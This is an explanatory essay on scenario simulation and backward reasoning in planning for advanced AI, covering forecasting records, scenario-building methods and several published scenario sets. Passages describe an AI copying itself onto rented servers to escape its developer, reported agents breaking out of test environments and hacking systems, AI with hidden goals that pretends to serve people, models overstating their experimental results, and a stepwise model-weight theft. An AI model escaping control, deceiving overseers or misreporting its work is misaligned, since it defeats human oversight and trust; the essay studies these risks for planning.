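# Scenario simulation and backward reasoning in planning for advanced AI

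## Why planning for advanced AI cannot rest on a forecast

Scenario simulation and backward reasoning are two families of planning methods for people who must act before they know what is coming. In scenario simulation, planners start from a situation and run it forward, in a written story, a game or a computer model, to find out where it might lead. Backward reasoning means choosing an outcome to reach or avoid and working out what would have to be true for it to happen. Armed forces, water engineers and emergency agencies used such methods long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence.

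Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. Governments are now deciding which laws to pass and which agencies to build for such systems, and companies are deciding how fast to develop them. A trustworthy forecast would make these decisions easier, but nobody has one.

### Deep uncertainty

Planners call this situation deep uncertainty. The DMDU Society, a professional association for the study of decision making under deep uncertainty, uses the term when the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on what model relates actions to consequences, what probabilities to put into it, or which consequences matter and how much.

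Ordinary risk, by contrast, can be estimated from experience. A woman who has driven to the same office a few hundred times knows that the drive usually takes half an hour and that about one morning in twenty it takes fifty minutes. She can therefore weigh a small chance of being late against the sleep she would lose by leaving earlier. Now suppose she and her husband are deciding whether to move abroad for a job. They disagree about whether the move would help her career or stall it, which is a dispute about the model. They have no record of similar moves from which to estimate the chance that the new firm survives. And he cares more than she does about living near his parents. She could improve her estimate of the drive by making more trips, but they have no comparable way to settle whether to move. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, treats the uncertainties that cannot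 readily be expressed as probabilities as the more important ones and the hardest to handle.

AI policy has all three disputes at once. The liveliest argument about the model concerns the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI good enough to do AI research would make itself better at an ever faster rate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects the main positions. Ramez Naam argues that each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup in research, and that keeping up the pace will take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In contrast, staff at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed in a report that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress.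 In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) uses a different model, treating AI as a "normal" technology to which society adapts, unless and until some discontinuity such as self-improvement breaks the pattern. The choice of model matters a great deal to regulators, who may have years to watch and correct on Naam's account but may have only months in an explosion.

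People who agreed on the model and every probability could still disagree about values. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points out that the strategy that most reduces the danger from AI may differ from the one that most reduces the overall danger to humanity, because AI could help reduce other dangers. The calculation also changes if AI systems themselves turn out to matter morally.

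### The record of AI forecasts

A forecaster normally estimates probabilities by starting with a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar past cases. The most serious questions about AI have no similar past cases. As Convergence Analysis observes, nobody can count how many times humanity has come through a comparable transition and how many times it has failed.

Asking experts does not solve this problem. In a large survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave very different answers to the same question and that changing the wording changed the answers. Convergence Analysis quotes their conclusion that even the pooled answers are not an accurate guide. Wording has also caused trouble for a newer expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers of its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, found an error in how the post handled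 a question framed as a prediction about later judgements, and the institute revised both the post and the report.

The most ambitious attempt to get past these problems was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers gave them incentives to persuade each other. After months of debate that ran to millions of words, the experts still put the chance of human extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did. Neither group had persuaded the other, which puzzled the organisers because the participants had seen each other's arguments.

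One might hope to settle the matter by checking which camp predicts better. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did so, in July 2025. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had on average given 9.7% to what actually happened and experts 24.6%. Yet over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because they also erred the other way, expecting too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture. Individual forecasters did no better than two crude rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". (That comparison flatters the rules somewhat, as many questions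 concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.)

The most awkward finding for planners is that accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. So far, then, forecasters' track records give little help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophic risk to base a plan on.

Forecasts over a single year look better, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of them fairly junior and inclined to expect rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research, but missed by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test. They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue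 of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of biological and chemical weapons risk to "high", which it did. They expected public concern about technology to be about three times as high as it was. A plan for society depends much more on these questions of danger, money and politics than on test scores.

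The panel behind the launch post, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, now surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half the variation in its experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. So even a planner who knew which expert to believe would eliminate only about half the variation. The median expert in that report gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Zvi's *AI #196* recounts that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. An early result does not refute a 60% forecast, but here, as with the Olympiad, AI progressed faster than forecasters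 expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the panel's April and May 2026 survey, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before 2039. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring a system on sale that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

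AI has nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about whether something will happen. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters ahead of the top AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. But a planner needs to know what would happen if a government did one thing rather than another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, tests about a year earlier showed AI forecasters doing significantly worse on such conditional questions, and the experts consulted in late 2026 still placed them below the top superforecasters.

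### The spread of views in late 2026

Individual commentators disagree even more than the panel's medians suggest. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). Two weeks later he hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence, AI far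 beyond any human, in 2027.

In lectures that month, Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, saw a "high risk" of AI taking control of world events within three years, and roughly even odds if companies built it by the fastest and easiest route (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He added that any such number rests on subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or reference class behind it. The opinions also shift quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November, according to Patel's summary of an interview that Zvi (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast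 With Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government would exist within a year. These figures describe different events, so they do not measure a change in one belief, but they do show that a plan could not have relied much on the September numbers.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either figure calls for a serious plan. That seems right about whether to prepare, but less clearly right about how. A government that expects the transition next year has to work with existing laws and agencies, while one that expects it in 2040 can negotiate a treaty and train inspectors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that would fail, with no fallback, if superintelligence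 does not arrive that year.

Waiting for better forecasts may not help, because the hardest period to predict could be the one that matters most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI will eventually do AI research from end to end, and in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) he expects a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" after that.

### Predict, then act; monitor and adapt

The usual way to plan is to predict the future and then choose the action that suits it best. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* calls this "predict-then-act" and says it works well when uncertainties are small. Under deep uncertainty, an action tuned to one future can do badly in a slightly different one. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes such policies as "brittle to surprise".

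A plan based on a forecast can fail even when the forecast is nearly right. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. A respiratory pandemic did come, but the preparations had not allowed for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues worry that the same system will prepare Britain even less well for AI, because the national assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks it rates as extremely unlikely.

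Under the alternative, "monitor and adapt", planners need confidence in a decision rather than in a prediction. They look for actions that do acceptably well across many futures, and several formal rules exist for choosing such actions. They also agree in advance on signposts, which are observable events or measurements that will lead them to change course. Some AI companies already do something similar with "if-then commitments", under which they apply specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, no matter when that happens.

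One weakness of this approach is that people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, that outsiders have no reliable way to check them, and that competition tends to override voluntary restraint. Speed is the more worrying problem. Adapting takes time, so a signpost is useful only if somebody has prepared the response before reaching it. Christiano doubts that present methods of risk assessment would detect in time that a rapid intelligence explosion was going wrong.

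A plan should not depend on one forecast coming true, but forecasts are still useful. Hardly any strategy works in every future, so planners must sometimes judge which futures deserve more weight. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios partly as a way to discover which questions are worth forecasting.

### Simulation and deduction

Planners can use two methods to find actions that would work across a range of possible futures. In simulation, they start from a given situation and work forward through one possible future. In deduction, they start from stated premises, such as a goal, a failure or the incentives of the people involved, and work out what must follow. The most common form of deduction in planning is reasoning backward from an outcome.

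An example from Mengesha and colleagues uses both scenario simulation and backward reasoning. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud servers. A planner simulates the first hours, asking who would notice, whom they would call, and what the model could be doing meanwhile. The planner then starts from the goal of stopping the model and reasons backward. Stopping it requires shutting down the servers, which requires access to the cloud provider and the legal power to order a shutdown. Using that power requires an agency responsible for the problem, and the agency can act only if someone detects the escape and reports it. If no law grants the power today, the planner has found a gap.

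No one needed to estimate how likely the escape is to find this gap. The probability matters later, when the government must decide whether closing this gap is worth more than closing another. But a legal power over cloud providers might help in many different emergencies, so its value does not depend only on this scenario.

### Existential security

Working backward requires a goal, which in this field is usually existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing control over the future, is negligible and stays so. The requirement that the risk stay negligible makes this state much harder to reach than it sounds.

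Suppose the world reduces the risk of such a catastrophe to 1% a year and holds it there. The chance of avoiding one for a hundred years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The risk over the century is therefore about 63%, and over a long enough period it approaches certainty. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% only slows this down, since the total risk still reaches about 63% after a thousand years.

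The total chance of catastrophe stays limited if the yearly risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. However long this continues, the yearly risks never add up to more than 10%, and the total chance of catastrophe cannot exceed their sum. (Over the long run it is about 9.5%, slightly less than the sum, because a catastrophe can happen only once.) The percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

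| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | approaches 100% |
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% | approaches 100% |
| 1%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1%, halving each year | 2% | 2% |
| 5%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 40% | 40% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | approaches 100% |

The last row shows that a falling yearly risk is not enough for a lasting chance of survival; the yearly risks must also have a finite sum. If the risk is 1% in year one, a half of 1% in year two, a third of 1% in year three and so on, it shrinks forever, but the yearly figures add up without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. It could still take a very long time, since the chance of catastrophe within the first million years is only about 13%.

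Even if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum, the total can be far too large. Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years is slightly more than 5% a year if spread evenly. If the risk started at that level and fell by a tenth every year, the total would still be over 40%, most of it in the first decade. The starting level matters as much as the rate of decline, which is why so much planning concerns the next few years.

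Convergence Analysis accepts that a plan under which risk keeps falling may be out of reach at first, and suggests that a more achievable plan could buy time for a better one. A steady 1% yearly risk adds up to nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, so a pause of that kind is worthwhile only if people use it to bring the yearly risk down.

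## Building a set of scenarios

Planners who give up on a single forecast still need specific futures to test plans against. Most teams build a set of scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures that need not be likely but should differ in ways that affect the decision. They list the uncertainties that matter most, give each a few possible values, combine the values, and discard combinations that contradict themselves. They then choose a few of the remaining combinations that differ widely from each other and write each one up as a story. Planners make a judgement at almost every step, and they don't test plans against the futures they discard early.

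### How the combinations multiply

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, uses the term "strategic parameters" for the uncertain features of the world that determine which strategy is best. Convergence Analysis, which adopted the term, lists examples such as how soon transformative AI arrives, how abruptly it improves, and how hard it is to make such systems do what their developers intend. Some parameters are fixed facts that people do not yet know. People can change others, though which ones they can change depends partly on who is planning. A small company has to accept international safety standards as they are, but a large government can help write them.

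The simplest sets vary one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek considered three futures: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic varied the difficulty of technical safety, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Combining these two lists gives a 3×3 grid of nine scenarios. Business planners most commonly use only the two extremes of two parameters, which gives a 2×2 grid of four.

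A grid is useful because the best value for one parameter can depend on another. Considering each parameter separately, someone might prefer general intelligence to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and safety to be easy rather than hard. But if safety is easy, the same person might want the technology sooner, since its benefits would arrive sooner.

The number of combinations multiplies with each added parameter. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would still work as AI advanced, chose five parameters. Four had three values each and the fifth had six, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 parameters with 47 values between them, covering the technology itself, the race between countries, the main dangers and the institutions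 in charge. Those values combine in 15,116,544 ways, which would take just under 29 years of continuous work to review at one minute each.

Hua and Belfield avoided the problem by taking the parameters mostly one at a time. In the earlier version of their paper, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), they argue that enforcement gets harder if AI develops quickly, because a fine may arrive years after the injured competitors have closed. It gets easier if computing power is the scarce input, because regulators can measure and divide computers more easily than talent, or if one developer dominates, because its market power is easier to establish. But they also note that a developer linked to a state may escape the law through sovereign immunity. A reader who took each parameter separately might miss that if the dominant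 developer is also linked to a state, the advantage of having only one could disappear entirely.

### Ruling out combinations in pairs

General morphological analysis narrows a large set of combinations of parameter values without requiring the analyst to read them all. The analyst takes each pair of values from different parameters and decides whether both could be true in the same world. If not, the analyst discards every combination containing that pair.

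Suppose a team planning for 2032 settles on three parameters. AI progress may stall, continue steadily or become explosive. The best models may belong to one developer, to several, or to anyone who cares to download them. The United States and China may be in an arms race over AI, in uneasy competition, or bound by a treaty that limits it. That makes 27 combinations. The team then rules out six pairs:

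- stalled progress and a single leading developer, because rivals catch up once the leader stops moving;
- stalled progress and an arms race, because governments would lose interest in racing;
- stalled progress and a treaty, because nobody would spend years negotiating one;
- explosive progress and the best models open to anyone, because a model would be out of date by the time others had it running;
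- open models and an arms race, because racing governments would stop their companies from publishing;
- open models and a treaty, because no inspector could enforce limits on files that anyone can copy.

The table lists the relations between the two countries that remain possible in each case.

| AI progress | One developer | Several developers | Anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | none | competition | competition |
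| Steady | all three | all three | competition |
| Explosive | all three | all three | none |

Fifteen combinations remain. (Each of the six forbidden pairs occurs in three combinations, but together they rule out fewer than 18 because several combinations contain more than one forbidden pair.) The team can read through all fifteen in an afternoon and pick some that differ as much as possible. For instance, it could pick three, no two of which share a value: stalled progress with open models and uneasy competition; steady progress with several developers and a treaty; and explosive progress with one developer and an arms race.

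The method saves no work in an example this small, which has 27 pairs to check and 27 combinations, but it saves work in larger ones. Kilian and colleagues' 47 values form only about a thousand pairs, compared with 15 million combinations.

The weakness is that each exclusion depends on someone's theory of how the world works. A team that wrongly rules out one pair also excludes every scenario containing it, and nothing in the finished set shows that those scenarios are missing.

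### Choosing scenarios by expert survey

Kilian and colleagues relied on experts for much of this judgement. They surveyed specialists about their expectations for each parameter, then ran the morphological analysis by computer to find four scenarios that best matched the clusters in the answers. They named these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence", and wrote a narrative for each.

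This reduces 15 million combinations to a manageable number, and it relies on more than one team's intuitions. But Convergence Analysis objects that the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them. The objection seems right. A set built this way is better evidence of what experts believed in 2022 than of what could happen, and the problem is more serious given how often experts have underestimated AI. If those surveyed gave too little weight to very fast progress, combinations containing it would fall outside the clusters and never become scenarios. The planner would then be unprepared for the futures that experts are bad at foreseeing.

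### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, selected the parameters for its scenarios itself and used experts mainly as critics. Its team began in August 2024 with 25 parameters and kept nine. They wanted parameters that would change major decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. For example, they left out a Chinese move against Taiwan because it would act through other parameters, and job losses because they would mainly be an effect of other parameters.

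The nine that remained were yes-or-no questions with fairly strict definitions. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as achieved if AI agents could make the whole AI research and development process at least three times faster. The others cover useful AI agents, guardrails against misuse, an alignment method that works even on systems too capable for humans to check, a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, powerful models that anyone can download, a US–China race and a multilateral safety agreement. Nine such questions have 512 (2^9) possible sets of answers.

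The team ruled out an arms race in a world without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not treat AI as a supreme security priority without it. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512. Another exclusion needed three parameters at once. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of everybody, and a narrow American lead is less than a year, so an American front-runner contradicts a narrow lead. The Centre decided that both could hold only if countries had agreed to develop AI together. (Strictly, a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would also fit both definitions, with no agreement at all.)

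The Centre also excluded some futures for reasons other than consistency. It left out those in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, explaining that they are plausible but that misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for. This is a defensible way to keep a set short, but it can bias policy tests. An official who uses the set to test a ban on open models will find few scenarios in which powerful open models do no great harm, so the ban will look better than it should.

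The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines and showed drafts to 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, deliberately inviting nobody directly affiliated with the industry. In the first draft, the team assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, it wrote both endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents each finished story in instalments covering a few months to a year or two, with two endings.

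| Scenario | Main course | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, AI agents stay unreliable and investors lose interest | Cheap, widely shared AI; or a wave of cybercrime using open models |
| Big AI | Three American companies take about 85% of the market for advanced AI | AI does 40% of US cognitive work by 2029; or the companies force governments to drop regulations |
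| Diplomacy | An AI model copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027, and the alarm brings governments together | A treaty with licences for developers; or a pause that mistrust wears away |
| Arms Race | The US and China build secret state projects with their AI companies | War over Taiwan; or an armed truce among three blocs |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and moves faster than people can follow | Abundance under machine-led government; or AI that only pretended to serve people |

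### AI Scenarios 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, updates scenarios that the office drew up in 2023 and published in 2025. For the 2023 set, the office chose five "critical uncertainties" with help from more than 70 experts: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Taking only the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. Checking whether the outcomes were compatible with one another left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most varied and informative.

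The office kept this framework for the 2026 version, published in June with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, but separated AI's effect on jobs from its adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing workers. That made six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
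|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many developers compete at the frontier and that the public can use the best systems. The scores cover the range that the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, but organisations keep it under tight control and the economy gains little. In Transformation Economy, AI automates most work that a person could do remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI systems with hidden goals already control critical infrastructure.

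The changes since 2023 reflect a large shift in expectations. The old slow scenario was called "AI Disappoints", but the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could keep finding uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1, so a world of powerful and badly controlled open models now counts as a slowdown. The office merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off, which made room for Augmented Growth, a new and more hopeful scenario in which AI mostly assists workers and allied countries agree on safety standards. One reason for the revision was the growth in the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time. METR measured this length at around four minutes of human work in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026.

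Open Frontier also shows how much an exclusion can matter. In that scenario, progress has slowed, Chinese open models are standard outside the US and Europe, and rivalry between the US and China is severe. The imaginary team in the earlier example would have discarded a very similar scenario, because it ruled out combining an arms race with either stalled progress or open models. Restoring those two pairs would leave the team with 18 combinations instead of 15. The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out an arms race without automated research, but the British office included a similar scenario among its five.

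### The scenarios and the events of 2026

Both sets contain statements we can already check, though the Centre's have had more time to be proved wrong. The Plateau has been the least accurate so far. In that scenario, AI progress has flattened by late 2026 and companies can no longer raise money to train larger models. But AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that November, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that just five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to AI (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*).

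The other stories are partly right, more often about what happens than about when. In *Big AI*, large European computing centres start work in early 2026, but in November the president of the European Commission was still presenting them as plans (Xinhua, November 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). In *Diplomacy*, Britain and Canada host a security summit in September 2026, and an AI escapes its developer's control in late 2027. The nearest counterpart to the escape came early, as Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

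In Arms Race, a leading company shows the US government in the second half of 2026 that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, and that they had told the government first. Chinese companies in the story stop publishing their models at about this time, but Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) describes a Chinese model, published in November, that led all those available for download. The story also includes a secret American state project, and outsiders cannot check whether a real one exists.

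In Take-off, AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall progress speeds up by only 50% because companies lack the computing power to test every idea. AI agents also exaggerate their experimental results to please the researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method. They achieved 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent human method, and they also overstated their work in their write-ups. This is better evidence for the exaggeration described in the scenario than for the predicted speed-up.

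The Centre deserves only limited credit for these matches, because five stories with ten endings contain so many events that some were bound to resemble whatever happened. The comparison still gives planners a reason to spend less time on the Plateau, at least in its original form, and to stop treating the dates in the other stories as a timetable.

Most of the dated statements in *AI Scenarios 2030* concern 2028 or later, but part of its minimum score for capability is already out of date. At that score, AI in 2030 supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Four months after publication, an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (Anthropic, October 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*). Other parts of the minimum,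 such as trouble with long, open-ended tasks, still look plausible, and the Epoch AI result fits them. But a department that wants to test its policy against slow AI progress should now assume a higher minimum capability than the one in Slow Burn.

### Choosing the axes

Readers cannot keep nine parameters in mind, so planners usually present a set along fewer axes than they used to build it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges the five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many develop the most advanced AI. This arrangement is easy to remember and suits a European audience worried about dependence on a few American companies. But it leaves out whether anyone has solved alignment, which accounts for much of the difference between the two endings of Take-off. A government that planned only along these two axes might focus entirely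 on how fast AI progresses and how many actors develop it, and neglect alignment research.

It is also difficult to choose axes that are independent. If two axes move together, some corners of the grid describe implausible worlds, and the second axis adds little. The Government Office for Science wants its axes to be independent, yet it also expects faster progress to tend to weaken security and cooperation. Its scenarios pair the highest capability score only with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. That may be the most likely combination, but it means planners can't use the five scenarios to work out what Britain would need to do in a take-off if the AI were well controlled. The office admits a similar problem with its assumption that more capable AI will be more widely used, since law, culture or cost could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces.

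The right axes also depend on who is deciding. The office leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it assumed that advanced AI would exist instead of treating capability as uncertain. Its officials cared more about whether the health service could deploy such systems and whether it would become locked into one supplier. They kept three of the five scenarios and extended them further into the future. Assuming advanced AI is sensible for a department that mainly wants to prepare for large changes, but it means the department can't use the scenarios to identify spending that would be wasted if progress slowed.

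### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Neither set includes likelihoods for its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it. The Government Office for Science says likelihoods are out of scope and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

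Scenario writers have good reasons to leave out probabilities. Once a scenario is labelled the most likely, officials may plan only for that one, which brings back the reliance on a single forecast that scenarios were meant to avoid. Probabilities also add up to 100% only over outcomes that exclude each other and together cover everything, and the British scenarios do neither. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to pass from one into another. In addition, each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Such a low figure would be little help in deciding whether the general type of future is worth preparing for.

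However, planners who refuse to give numbers still have to judge which futures deserve more weight, and they leave readers to supply their own numbers, perhaps without noticing. Two of the five British scenarios involve a slowdown, so a busy minister could easily conclude that a slowdown has a 40% chance. The builders have also already judged likelihood while making the scenarios. Ruling out a pair as implausible means giving it a probability close to zero, and experts who vote on a shortlist may well favour the futures they find believable.

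The case for some probabilities therefore seems stronger, provided that planners attach them to parameters and not to whole stories. People can define, dispute and revise a claim such as "an intelligence explosion before 2029", as Erdil and Kokotajlo have done, with estimates of about 20% and above 50% respectively. Planners often do not need to choose between such estimates. Suppose an emergency AI agency would cost £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage if an explosion came. It would be worth building if the chance of an explosion were above 5%, so on these invented numbers both men should support it. If it cost £600 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the government would have to decide whose estimate to believe.

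## Writing out one future step by step

Planners can outline several futures, or they can write out a single future month by month, in enough detail for readers to check it against events. The best-known examples about AI come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In 2021 he wrote an imagined history of the next five years. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which continues to superintelligence and beyond.

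The writers start from the present and describe how they think the next period, say six months, will most likely go. Then they ask what the leading AI company, its rivals, governments and the public would each do, and use those moves to set up the next period. If a step looks implausible, they go back and change whatever led to it. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) contrasts this with ordinary storytelling, in which an author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. An author who has decided on a catastrophe will be tempted to make the officials in the story a little slower than real ones.

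### What the detail adds

In *AI 2027*, China steals an American AI model, and writing the scenario out step by step meant working out how. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, fill about 2.5 terabytes. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into 25 servers and copy 4% of the file from each, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic. Each piece leaves the building in under five minutes. The obvious defence is to close the data centres' fast connections, but the centres that train the model need those connections to exchange weights with one another. A minister could learn from this account which security measure would help most and why the company would resist it, whereas a summary would show only that security matters.

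In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. But it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so British officials never see the powerful models it keeps for internal use. Real officials could quickly close this loophole once they noticed it. Kokotajlo recommends testing policies this way, by writing out how they would work in practice. He discussed this idea, "scenario scrutiny", with the law scholar Kevin Frazier.

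Writing a story can also change the writer's mind. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said that a future he had dismissed sometimes made sense at every step once he wrote it down, while other futures had plot holes he could not fix. Some questions came up only as he wrote. In 2021, he had imagined chatbots with huge audiences, so he had to decide what the chatbots would say when asked about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having any and later allow more nuanced answers, a prediction he now considers partly right.

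The 2021 essay did well for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo foresaw AI that writes "notes to self" before it answers, groups of AI agents that review each other's work, training runs costing over $100 million and American limits on chip exports to China. He expected the export limits in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, both happened in late 2022. His larger errors included expecting new chip factories to open sooner than they did and thinking AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives by 2026.

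Kokotajlo meant to continue that essay all the way to artificial general intelligence, but he "chickened out", as he admits in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Making *AI 2027*

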